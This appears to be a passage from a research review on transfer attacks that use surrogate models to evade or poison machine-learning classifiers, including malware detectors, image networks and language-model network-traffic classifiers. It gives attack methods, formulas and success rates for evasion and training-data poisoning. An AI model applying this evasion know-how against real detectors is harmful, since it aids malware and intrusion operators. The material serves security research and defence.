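Demontis and colleagues ran the same comparison for poisoning attacks that aim to raise the victim's overall error rate. The attacker starts with a mislabeled training point and calculates how moving it slightly and retraining the surrogate would change the surrogate's loss on clean validation data. The attacker then moves the point in the direction that raises this loss and adds it to the victim's training set. In the digit experiment, the victim had 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones.

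The contrast with evasion is clearest for the RBF SVMs, where poisoning worked better when the surrogate had the same level of regularisation as the victim. With all 125 poisoning points, poison computed on the weakly regularised surrogate raised the weakly regularised victim's error from 3 to 42 per cent, while poison from the strongly regularised surrogate raised it to 10 per cent. The strongly regularised victim's error was 4 per cent with poison from the weakly regularised surrogate and 13 per cent with poison from the strongly regularised one.

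Demontis and colleagues conclude that surrogates used for poisoning should match the victim's complexity, except for logistic and ridge surrogates. When the victim was the weakly regularised linear SVM, the strongly regularised logistic surrogate caused 40 per cent error, while a matching SVM caused only 29 per cent. The white-box attack, which used the victim itself, caused 34 per cent, less than the attack using the logistic surrogate. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better optimum than the victim's own gradient does.

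They explain the difference from evasion by saying that the poisoning loss is fairly stable for most classifiers, so alignment matters more. Their correlations support this only modestly. On the digits, the correlation between alignment and the ratio of transferred to white-box error was 0.31 for poisoning, compared with 0.91 for evasion.

The evidence for this contrast also comes mainly from the digits. A second poisoning experiment, on face photographs with 300 training images for each model, found no significant difference between weakly and strongly regularised surrogates at 20 per cent poisoning. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets. On the digits, poisoning had little effect on forests, whose error was 5 or 6 per cent whatever the surrogate, possibly because they can fit a few odd points without changing their predictions elsewhere.

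### How far the complexity finding extends

Each pair has only two levels of regularisation, which is too few to show where a heavily regularised surrogate stops learning the task. Complexity is comparable only within one algorithm, so the advice to use a simple surrogate is advice about how to set that algorithm's parameters. However, the success of linear surrogates against neural victims suggests that the advice may apply more broadly when the task is nearly linear. Telling 8s from 9s is such a task, since linear models classified 97 or 98 per cent of the images correctly. The findings may not apply to much larger networks, because their smoothness depends on more than a penalty on the weights.

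The attacker in Demontis and colleagues' experiments also had ideal data, since the surrogate and victim drew their samples from the same source and used the same features. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) makes this criticism and attributes the weak transfer between its own three detectors largely to their different feature spaces. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, distinguishes gaps in training period, classifier and feature representation, and also tests all three together. Demontis and colleagues tested only a gap in classifier. Sampling noise was therefore one of the main reasons their models differed, and regularisation reduces its effect. If the victim uses other features or newer data, regularisation may make the surrogate more stable but still leave it a poor match for the victim.

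Recent work on tabular data bears only indirectly on the finding about regularisation, since it mostly compares kinds of model. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies transfer within and between families such as large pretrained table models, tree ensembles and neural networks. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, logistic regression was on average as good a surrogate as XGBoost. *NetGuise* (2026) trains a generator to disguise network traffic. Against one traffic classifier, its disguises succeeded 84.2 per cent of the time when trained on a higher-capacity surrogate and 72.6 per cent when trained on a smaller one. This is evidence against a general rule that smaller surrogates are better, but it doesn't contradict the finding about regularisation, because the two surrogates had different architectures.

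How well the attacker fits the surrogate can also matter more than which type of model it is. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, measured transfer in both directions between a small neural network and a simulated quantum classifier. With a poorly fitted surrogate, attacks transferred more than four times as strongly in one direction as in the other, and fitting the surrogate correctly removed the difference. They also found that testing with transferred attacks can make a victim look much more robust than it is. A quantum-kernel SVM kept an F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.52 under a transferred attack, but fell to 0.01 under a white-box attack.

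Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, come closest to the idea that instability reduces transfer, though they varied the attack rather than the surrogate. They described Windows programs by 30 numerical features and attacked a random forest that was 88 per cent accurate. Their surrogate, a small neural network trained on the forest's labels, was only 74 per cent accurate. One-step FGSM made the forest misclassify up to 52.9 per cent of the altered samples, while ten-step PGD reached at most 45.2 per cent. Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD overfits the surrogate.

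A simpler explanation may be that PGD used less of the allowed budget, since its changes were on average 21 per cent shorter than FGSM's. If PGD had overfitted, it should also have fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM did. But dividing the reported success rates on the forest by the reported transfer scores gives a success rate on the surrogate of about 66 per cent for both attacks, at every budget. The digit experiments suggest that forests may also be sensitive to small changes in many features at once, which would favour FGSM because it changes every feature by the full amount allowed.

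## Large comparisons of deep networks as surrogates

Networks that classify photographs have millions of parameters. Their smoothness depends on when training stops, which images they train on, and any penalty on the weights. Most comparisons of these networks as surrogates use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 3,072 features per image. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually scale each photograph to about 150,000 features. The budget normally caps the change to each colour value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight steps on a scale of 255.

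### Stopping the training early

The clearest case of a worse classifier making a better surrogate is a network that the attacker stops training too soon. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a copy after each one. Their "fully trained" surrogate is the copy with the lowest loss on validation images, which always came after epoch 80 and was 92 to 95 per cent accurate. An "undertrained" surrogate is an earlier copy with a higher loss. The table shows the accuracy of five separately trained victims under attack. Each attack used a ResNet18 surrogate, MI-FGSM (the iterated attack with momentum) and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

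| Victim | Accuracy before the attack | After attack from fully trained surrogate | After attack from undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| SENet18 | 94.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.1% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.9% | 26.6% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 95.6% | 15.9% | 2.2% |

On ImageNet, the undertrained surrogate did better in 22 of 25 pairings of surrogate and victim, though often by only a few points. The three exceptions all had a MobileNetV2 surrogate.

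Miller and Vosoughi define undertraining by loss, so these results don't show how much less accurate the better surrogates were than fully trained ones. The difference may have been small, because the best surrogates came shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), when accuracy usually jumps. Miller and Vosoughi also picked the best epoch in hindsight. But for every attack except one, the same epoch was best against all the victims, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models of their own.

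Gradient alignment, which many of these studies call gradient similarity, explains part of the gain. It rose sharply after epoch 30, when transfer improved, but in many cases it then stayed high while transfer got worse. The curvature of the surrogate's loss fits the later decline better. In every architecture except MobileNetV2, curvature reached a local minimum at the epoch with the best transfer. A regression on gradient similarity, its square, curvature and the surrogate's architecture explained 68 per cent of the variation in the victims' accuracy under attack. Late training thus seems to increase the curvature of the surrogate's loss without making its gradient much less similar to the victim's.

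The effect was weaker with Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each parameter, and absent when both networks had undergone effective adversarial training.

### A little robustness

Adversarial training can improve a surrogate if the training attacks are small. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained surrogates against attacks of increasing size on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. As the training attacks grew, transfer first rose and then fell.

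Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. As the training attacks get larger, the surrogate's loss becomes steadily smoother, but its gradients become steadily less similar to those of a normally trained victim. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is its greatest curvature in any direction. They suggest that the gradients become less similar because attacked images lie outside the distribution of natural ones, so the surrogate learns from different data than the victim did.

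To test that idea, they changed the training data in four other ways, including blending pairs of images, cutting out patches and softening the labels. All four lowered gradient similarity and worsened transfer. The methods that gave the best accuracy on new images produced the worst surrogates, which is direct evidence against choosing a surrogate by accuracy.

Penalties on the surrogate's gradient, which do not change the data, made the loss smoother in every case, but the smoothest surrogates did not always transfer best. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss, smoothed the surrogate less than a penalty on the input gradient but preserved more of its similarity to the victim. Zhang and colleagues got their best surrogates by combining the two. The finding that stronger regularisation helps therefore holds only while the surrogate still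 responds to the same features as the victim.

### Do robust networks make better surrogates?

Two recent studies seem to give opposite answers. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared normally and adversarially trained versions of four small ImageNet networks as surrogates. The victims were eight larger networks, again in both versions. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) ran nine attacks on 163 victims, of which 66 were defended CIFAR-10 models and 17 were defended ImageNet models. Most of these defences involve some form of robust training. The table gives the rise in the victims' error, in percentage points, averaged over models and, for the second study, over attacks.

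| Study, data and budget | Surrogate | Undefended victims | Defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | Undefended | 45.4 | 16.2 |
| | Defended | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| | Defended | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| | Defended | 19.3 | 8.1 |

The studies agree that defended victims are easier to fool with a defended surrogate. Accuracy would again have been a poor guide to choosing a surrogate. Awad and colleagues' defended victims averaged 64 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 78 per cent for the undefended versions, and the defended surrogates were only 59 to 65 per cent accurate.

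Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether a more robust surrogate works better. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a white-box attack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of these ten surrogates to attack the other defended models. The correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success lay between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ for all nine attacks, and they concluded that robustness did not matter. Ten surrogates are too few for that conclusion, because a measured correlation of 0.5 across ten points is compatible with a true one from about $-0.2$ to $0.86$. A straight-line correlation would also miss a rise that levels off, and there is a hint of one in their main experiment. With the four strongest attacks on defended CIFAR-10 victims, the least robust surrogate added 9 to 12 points of error, the median one 10 to 17 and the most robust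 one 11 to 16.

So the ranking result doesn't contradict Awad and colleagues, who compared defended surrogates with undefended ones but didn't rank the defended ones against each other. But the two studies did get opposite results when they compared defended and undefended surrogates on undefended victims. Awad and colleagues found the defended surrogate better in 27 of 32 pairings. Four of the five exceptions paired similar architectures, such as a small and a large vision transformer, where an undefended surrogate already had much in common with its victim.

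The conflict is most likely due to the difference in budget. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual budget of 16/255 exaggerates transfer, and they prefer 4/255. They counted only images that every model had classified correctly. At 16/255, PGD on a robust Swin-B transformer fooled four undefended networks on 78.5 per cent of images. At 4/255, PGD on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on only 5.6 per cent, close to what Fenaux and colleagues found for defended surrogates at that budget. The surrogate changed along with the budget, so the comparison only suggests that the budget matters.

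Wang and colleagues attribute much of the success at 16/255 to general damage to the image. They also report that PGD on an undefended ResNet-50, with the same budget, fooled the three other undefended networks on only 6.2 per cent of images, so a change of that size is not enough by itself. The robust surrogate must have supplied a better direction. Awad and colleagues suggest what that direction might be. In their example of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one on feather texture and background. Changes to whole objects may need a large budget but then affect almost any network.

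The defences also differed in strength. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks against changes of only 2/255, while the standard for defended ImageNet models in the collection that Fenaux and colleagues used is 4/255. Awad and colleagues' surrogates may have been robust enough to gain smoothness without losing much similarity, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. The victims also had little resistance to changes larger than those used in training, since white-box PGD at 5/255 already reduced the robust networks to between 3 and 13 per cent accuracy.

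The results also depend on the attack. LGV, one of the nine attacks that Fenaux and colleagues ran, first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and then attacks the models produced during that training. With the median defended surrogate, LGV raised the error of undefended CIFAR-10 victims by 86 points, while no other attack raised it by more than 24. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training undoes the surrogate's robustness.

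### What robust models share

In Wang and colleagues' study, PGD at 4/255 transferred between four robust classifiers on an average of 5.8 per cent of images, so the phrase "One Breach Exposes the Family" in the study's title is too strong for classifiers. Even white-box attacks on these classifiers succeeded on only 14 to 42 per cent of images, so the transferred attacks kept about 18 per cent of the white-box effect. An attack designed for transfer did about as well as plain PGD, at 5.9 per cent.

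Wang and colleagues compare models without relying on the exact size of their gradients. For each model, they map whether increasing each colour value of an image raises the loss, lowers it or hardly changes it, and then take the cosine between two models' maps. Robust classifiers had positively aligned maps even when their architectures differed. When at least one model in a pair was undefended, the maps had almost no alignment and attacks rarely transferred between the two. The same pattern appeared when the researchers swapped the image encoder in a system that answers questions about pictures. Attacks transferred between robust encoders in 6 to 12 per cent of cases, and from an ordinary encoder to robust ones in less than 1 per cent.

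Purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before it reaches the classifier, did much worse. With a fast purifier as the surrogate, attacks at 4/255 succeeded on an average of 80.4 per cent of images across eight other purifiers and an unprotected classifier. But the surrogate and victim pipelines contained the same classifier. This isolates the purifier's contribution, but it also gives the attacker the part of the system that produces the label, so the rate is weak evidence of how well the attacks would work against a victim whose classifier is unknown.

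### Whether to disclose a defence

If defended surrogates work better on defended victims, an attacker gains from knowing whether the victim has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues estimated this gain with a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a defended or undefended model, the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the victim's error rate. The payoffs for the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet were as follows.

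| | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If both sides choose in secret, neither has a single best choice. The defender should use the undefended model 21.5 per cent of the time, which gives an expected error of 36.07 per cent. A defender who must announce the choice does best with the defended model. The attacker matches that choice, and the error is 36.41 per cent, so disclosure raises the error by 0.34 points. It did so in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure raised the error by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not change it on CIFAR-10.

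Even these small losses from disclosure come mostly from mistakes the models make without any attack. The undefended ImageNet victims misclassified 24.22 per cent of unaltered images and the defended ones 28.34 per cent. If the payoff counts only the errors the attack adds, the bottom row of the table becomes 10.62 and 8.07, the defended model is better against both surrogates, and disclosure causes no loss. The same recalculation removes the loss in seven of the eleven cases. A defender may reasonably care about all errors, but the result is weak evidence that secrecy protects a model from transferred attacks. The comparisons are more useful for showing that tests using only undefended surrogates make defended CIFAR-10 models look safer than they are. The best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points of error to these models, and the best from a defended one added 17.2.

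### Mismatched architecture, class balance and data

A surrogate and its victim differ in more than their defences. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) varied three things that an attacker usually has to guess: the source of the data, the architecture and the class balance. They collected images from Bing and Google for three two-class tasks (bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women) and trained 72 models with three architectures and four class ratios, from 50:50 to 20:80. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. The attacks could make large changes, up to 0.3 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, as long as the image kept a minimum similarity to the original.

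Mismatched architectures reduced transfer most clearly. On images of men and women, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time when the architectures matched, whatever the data source or class balance. Transfer was much lower when they differed, and blurring, noise or a black square then often worked better than a gradient attack. But a shared architecture isn't enough if the models are trained in different ways. PGD examples made on Wang and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50 fooled their robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4 per cent of images.

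Class balance mainly affected the direction of the errors. Victims trained on 20 per cent men and 80 per cent women often misclassified altered images of men as women, but rarely the reverse. The evidence on data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues found that the distribution of success differed between attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims and attacks in the opposite direction. This does not show that attacks are less successful when the surrogate and victim are trained on data from different sources.

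They also conclude that less accurate victims are easier to fool, since attacks succeeded most on the hardest task. However, they tested images that the surrogate had classified correctly, so the success rates include images that the victim would have misclassified without an attack, and there are more of these on a hard task. Their results also do not refute the complexity finding of Demontis and colleagues, although they suggest otherwise. They rank complexity by the number of parameters across three different architectures, which does not measure how smoothly or stably a network responds.

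### Chance, and attempts to predict transfer

Two networks can differ even when everything the attacker controls is the same. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 102 copies of one network on the same CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random starting weights. Two copies served as surrogates and the other 100 as victims. With the same images and attack settings, the two surrogates gave the same outcome, success or failure, in 80 per cent of cases. Most of this agreement came from examples that fooled no victim, and agreement fell to 27 per cent when those examples were excluded.

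Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting whether a particular adversarial example will transfer is practically impossible. Their method makes that conclusion more likely, because it placed every example very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight difference between models determines whether the example transfers. Transfer should depend less on chance when attackers use their whole perturbation budget.

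Their other results also allow for some prediction of which attacks will succeed. They made 100 different adversarial versions of each of 1,000 digit images and measured what share of 100 victims each version fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all versions, but only 0.02 on average among versions of the same image. Some images are evidently much easier to attack than others, and an attacker could find them by training several models, but only if those models resemble the victim. When the victims were random forests, the average success rate rose from 8 to 74 per cent, but the number of networks an example fooled was only weakly correlated with the number of forests it fooled (0.24).

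Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, tried to predict transfer without running an attack. They passed the same images through two networks, projected the networks' internal feature vectors into a common low-dimensional space, and measured the distance between the two sets of points. Across combinations of five networks and three datasets, this distance had a correlation of $-0.56$ with the victim's accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. Dale and colleagues take this as evidence that similar features help attacks transfer. But they also state that lower accuracy means a more successful attack, which would mean that attacks tended to work better when the features differed more. The method also needs the victim's internal features, which few attackers would have.

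### Using several surrogates at once

An attacker who can't tell which surrogate is best can combine several. Gradient similarity shows when this is worth doing. Suppose each of $k$ surrogates has a cosine of $r$ with the victim's gradient and of $c$ with each of the other surrogates' gradients. If the attacker scales the $k$ gradients to equal length and adds them, the cosine between the sum and the victim's gradient is

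$$R_k=r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With $r=0.2$ and five surrogates, $R_k$ is 0.33 if the surrogates are as different from each other as from the victim ($c=0.2$), but only 0.22 if they are near-copies ($c=0.8$). Diversity helps because the surrogates' errors cancel, but a surrogate that differs from the others because it has learned something irrelevant lowers the average $r$. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on many models from the neighbourhood of one very good surrogate could transfer worse than attacks on that surrogate alone.

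The attacker can measure $c$ directly, but has to set aside some models as mock victims to estimate $r$. These should include both defended and undefended models if the attacker doesn't know whether the victim is defended.

### What applies to simple surrogates

Several of these effects disappear or take a simpler form with a linear surrogate. Logistic regression and SVMs with a fixed penalty have a single best solution, which depends on the training sample but not on the random starting weights. Smoothing doesn't help either, because a linear score is already smooth. Stopping gradient descent early still has some effect, because it keeps the weights small, much as a ridge penalty does. The sudden improvement after a cut in the learning rate is specific to training deep networks.

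Adversarial training has an exact counterpart. The worst change of up to $\varepsilon$ per feature lowers a linear model's margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights, so training against such changes means minimising

$$\sum_j \log\Big(1+e^{-\left(y_j(w\cdot x_j+b)-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\right)}\Big)$$

This penalises every weight and removes features whose signal is weak compared with $\varepsilon$. A small $\varepsilon$ can remove noisy weights and improve alignment, while a large one removes features that the victim uses. In the earlier example of 1,000 features with means of 0.1, training against changes of 0.1 or more would set every weight in the surrogate to zero. The rise and fall that Zhang and colleagues saw in deep networks is therefore plausible for logistic regression too, though their experiments don't test it.

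A mismatch in class balance should harm a linear surrogate less. If logistic regression describes the data well, changing the ratio of the classes shifts only the constant $b$, which does as little harm as the misplaced threshold of surrogate B in the earlier example. The asymmetry that Alecci and colleagues found could still matter in malware detection, where malicious files are usually the rare class. However, operators often set the threshold to allow a fixed rate of false alarms, which overrides the balance of the training data.

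The budgets are the hardest part to apply elsewhere. Most of the image studies measure similarity over all features. That measure had already predicted transfer less well on the Android malware, where the attacker could add only a few features, than on the digits.

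## Experiments on malware and network-traffic data

A malicious file must still run after an attacker alters it, and altered network traffic must still reach its destination. Attackers can therefore change fewer features in these data than in images, where they can make any pixel lighter or darker, and they can often change a feature in only one direction. Biggio and colleagues included a limit of this kind in their 2013 experiment on PDF files, which also compared an attacker who knows the target model's parameters with one who has only a surrogate.

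### PDF malware and a surrogate trained on 100 files

Each of the roughly 100 features was the number of times a certain keyword occurs in a PDF's structure, capped at 100. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts, by at most 50 in total. The data were 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues trained the victim on half of the files and used the other half for testing. They set the victim's threshold so that it flagged 0.5 per cent of legitimate files, then measured the share of malicious files that it missed.

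The surrogate was the same kind of model as the victim. It was trained on 100 files labeled by the victim, a fifth as many as in the victim's own training set. Training on the true labels instead gave similar results, because the victims classified almost all of these files correctly. The 100 files came from the test set, so the surrogate's training data included some of the files that the attack later altered.

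An attacker with full knowledge of a linear SVM could almost always evade it by adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file. Attacks that used a surrogate succeeded only slightly less often. The limit on total additions helps to explain why the surrogate needed so little training data. Against a linear model, the attack keeps adding the keyword with the strongest weight towards "legitimate" until it reaches the limit, so it works if the surrogate's top keyword also has a strong weight in the same direction in the target model.

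SVMs with an RBF kernel were harder to evade. Neural networks looked much more robust, even against an attacker with full knowledge, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to a weakness in the attack. Far from the boundary, a network's score hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero and the search stops after a few steps. They therefore added a term that draws the altered file towards legitimate ones:

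$$F(x)=\hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

The attacker minimises the surrogate's score for "malicious" together with a weighted term that rewards similarity to a set of legitimate files the attacker holds. This similarity fades with distance at an adjustable rate. Adding the term made neural networks much easier to evade, both with full knowledge and with a surrogate, but it made linear SVMs harder to evade because the search took a less direct path. A surrogate's gradient can thus be a poor guide even when the victim is easy to fool, and here the legitimate files provided the direction that the gradient lacked.

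The surrogate SVMs were weakly regularised ($C=100$) so that they would closely reproduce the victim's labels. Demontis and colleagues later found that weak regularisation makes surrogates worse, but here attacks using these surrogates were almost as effective as attacks with full knowledge of the victim. Biggio and colleagues did not try stronger regularisation, which might have worked even better. They also tested only one surrogate dataset size and did not report the surrogates' accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much that accuracy matters.

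### Feature lists and the files or traffic behind them

An attacker can easily produce a file with the desired keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues note that this is much harder with n-grams, short overlapping sequences of bytes or characters. Changing a single byte alters several n-grams at once, so a gradient attack can easily arrive at n-gram counts that no file has.

Features can also depend on each other. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, give the example of a medical record with height, weight and body mass index. A person who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms has an index of 22.9. An attack that raises only the index to 24 makes a small change, but the resulting record describes a person who cannot exist. Itzhakev and colleagues conclude that limiting the size of the change is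 not enough for such data. Traffic records have the same problem, since the number of packets times their mean size must equal the total number of bytes.

Attacks can often produce feature lists that match no real object. *NetGuise*, the study of disguised network traffic, reports that two earlier methods, BAP and Amoeba, produced valid packet sequences on average only 53 and 79 per cent of the time, respectively. Some of the flows that fooled a classifier therefore could not have been sent over a network.

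Limits on the changeable features also alter which surrogates are informative. The gradient of the toy mail filter was proportional to $(-3,\,4,\,-1)$ for sales words, past correspondence and links, and one surrogate's gradient was proportional to $(-2,\,3,\,6)$. Over all three features, the cosine was 0.34. A spammer can't rewrite the record of past correspondence, however, and over the two remaining features the cosine is

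$$\frac{(-3)(-2)+(-1)(6)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{40}}=0$$

so the surrogate is useless. If the attacker could change everything except the number of links, the cosine would be 0.998, and the same surrogate would be almost perfect.

Dependencies between features can also make a surrogate more useful than the alignment between its loss gradient $\hat g$ and the victim's gradient $g$ suggests. Suppose the attacker controls a few quantities $u$, such as the number of packets sent, which determine the features through $x=\phi(u)$. If $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the features with respect to $u$, a small action $\delta u$ raises the victim's loss by about $\delta u\cdot J^{\top}g$. The surrogate's usefulness then depends on the cosine between $J^{\top}\hat g$ and $J^{\top}g$. For example, if the victim uses only the packet count and the surrogate uses only the total number of bytes, their gradients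 are perpendicular. But sending more packets of the same size raises both features, so the attacker may still be able to use the surrogate to determine correctly whether to send more or fewer packets.

If the attacker can't influence any feature that the victim uses, $J^{\top}g$ is zero and no surrogate helps. *NetGuise* tested a classifier close to this case, which saw only the direction of packets. The attack could enlarge and delay packets but not change their direction. It made this classifier assign a chosen wrong label to 2.7 per cent of flows, compared with 82.4 per cent for a classifier that also saw size and timing. But the direction-only classifier was of little practical use, because its F1 score on unaltered traffic was 41.5 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent for the other classifier.

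### Three surrogates against language-model classifiers

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, from July 2026, sorts features by how much control the sender of a flow has over them. The sender directly controls some, such as the number of packets sent, and can influence others only indirectly. The remote machine or the monitoring system determines the rest. The attack changes only the directly controlled features, which number between 14 and 27 depending on the dataset. This prevents some impossible changes but not all, because a packet count can still take a fractional value and linked features can still become inconsistent.

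The victims were seven open language models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, each asked to classify a network flow written as a line of text. The attacker never queried the victim. The attack estimated the XGBoost surrogate's gradient by raising each feature by 0.001 and recording the change in the surrogate's loss. The table gives the attack's success rates with three surrogates, as a share of the flows that the victim classified correctly before the attack. Each rate is an average over three limits on the change to each feature, ranging from 0.05 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

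| Dataset | Victim | XGBoost | Small neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | LLaMA3-8B | 35.4% | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| NSL-KDD | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 30.3% | 25.7% | 42.2% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 76.8% | 77.4% | 82.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Gemma2-9B | 50.6% | 52.0% | 44.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3-8B | 59.4% | 49.9% | 40.4% |
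| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 47.9% | 47.8% | 56.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Qwen3-8B | 28.7% | 39.6% | 34.3% |
| Mean | | 50.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |

Logistic regression did better than XGBoost in four settings and worse in four, with differences of up to 19 points. With only eight settings, the 95 per cent interval for the average difference runs from about $-8$ to $+9$ points. The near-identical means are therefore weak evidence that the two surrogates are equally good, but stronger evidence that neither is much better overall. The study does not report the accuracy of any of the three surrogates, so we can't tell whether a less accurate surrogate did as well as a more accurate one.

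The study does report how often the XGBoost surrogate and the victims agreed, and uses this to explain why some attacks transferred better than others. Attacks that changed many features at once transferred better than a greedy attack, which changes one feature at a time, in all 27 combinations of language model and dataset. They also did better in nine of ten tests on two conventional victims, a neural network and LightGBM (an ensemble of trees like XGBoost). The exception was LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018, where surrogate and victim agreed on 98 per cent of flows and the greedy attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for attacks that changed many features. According to the study, the greedy attack exploits details of the surrogate's decision boundary that only a near-copy shares.

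Agreement between the surrogate and the victim did not reliably predict how often an attack succeeded. The language models agreed with the surrogate on 25 to 68 per cent of flows, and the main attack's average success rate on them ranged from 29 to 69 per cent across the five datasets. The conventional neural network agreed with the surrogate on 81 to 88 per cent of flows, but the attack fooled it 1 to 22 per cent of the time. Even among the LightGBM victims, the attack succeeded 8 per cent of the time on RT-IoT2022, where agreement was 93 per cent, and 44 per cent of the time on HIKARI-2021, where agreement was 90 per cent.

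One possible reason is that the language models are sensitive to almost any change in the text. On NSL-KDD, the attack fooled them on 27.4 per cent of flows with a budget of 0.01, and on only 28.9 per cent with a budget fifty times as large. If the attack succeeded mainly because of the direction taken from the surrogate, a longer step in that direction should have had more effect. The attack was also counted as successful when a model's answer matched none of the permitted labels, or when the model confused one type of network attack with another, although that would still raise an alarm.

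### What random noise achieves by itself

Comparing an attack with random changes made under the same limits shows whether its success depends on the surrogate. If the random changes succeed nearly as often, the victim model is easy to fool and the surrogate has contributed little.

The traffic study ran this test with the XGBoost surrogate and LLaMA3-8B at a budget of 0.15. On RT-IoT2022, the attack fooled the model on 60.7 per cent of flows, and random changes to the same features fooled it on 45.2 per cent. On HIKARI-2021, the rates were 12.6 and 8.9 per cent. Random changes were therefore more than 70 per cent as successful as the attack on both datasets. When the researcher presented the same features in JSON, the attack did slightly worse than random changes on RT-IoT2022 and 12 percentage points worse on HIKARI-2021. The surrogate and the model's weights were the same in both tests,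 so the layout of the text affected how informative the surrogate was.

The noise test makes the comparison of three surrogates harder to interpret. It did not cover the neural network or the logistic regression, but if noise accounts for much of the success in the other settings too, very different surrogates would have similar averages whatever they had learned. The greedy attack fooled LLaMA3-8B on only 0.5 per cent of RT-IoT2022 flows, averaged over budgets, which also suggests that changing many features matters more here than choosing the best ones.

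In a November 2026 study of XGBoost and two pretrained tabular models, Nassiri and colleagues compared the attack with noise at every budget. They first removed every feature that could classify more than 97 per cent of rows by itself, seven from CIC-IDS2017 and one from N-BaIoT. This made the test harder, because most surrogates would have learned to rely on such a feature. The attack could change all the remaining features, 75 in CIC-IDS2017 and 114 in N-BaIoT. The table gives the attack's lead over noise in percentage points, with the budget in standard deviations of each feature.

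| Victim | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at 0.20 (largest lead) | 54.3 at 0.30 (largest lead) |
| TabICL | 35.1 at 0.05, 0.6 at 0.50 | 0.1 at 0.05, 51.4 at 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 at 0.30 (largest lead) | 52.0 at 0.10 (largest lead), 38.6 at 0.50 |

Most of these leads are large, so the surrogates provided useful information about direction. For TabICL, the lead shrank as the budget increased on one dataset but grew on the other, so results from a single budget can be misleading.

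The surrogates' accuracy can't explain this variation. They agreed with the victims on 98 to 99 per cent of rows, and the victims made errors on fewer than 1 per cent, so the surrogates must have been roughly 97 to 99 per cent accurate throughout. However, the study varied the victims, datasets and budgets while keeping the same surrogate design, so it doesn't test whether a less accurate surrogate would have done as well.

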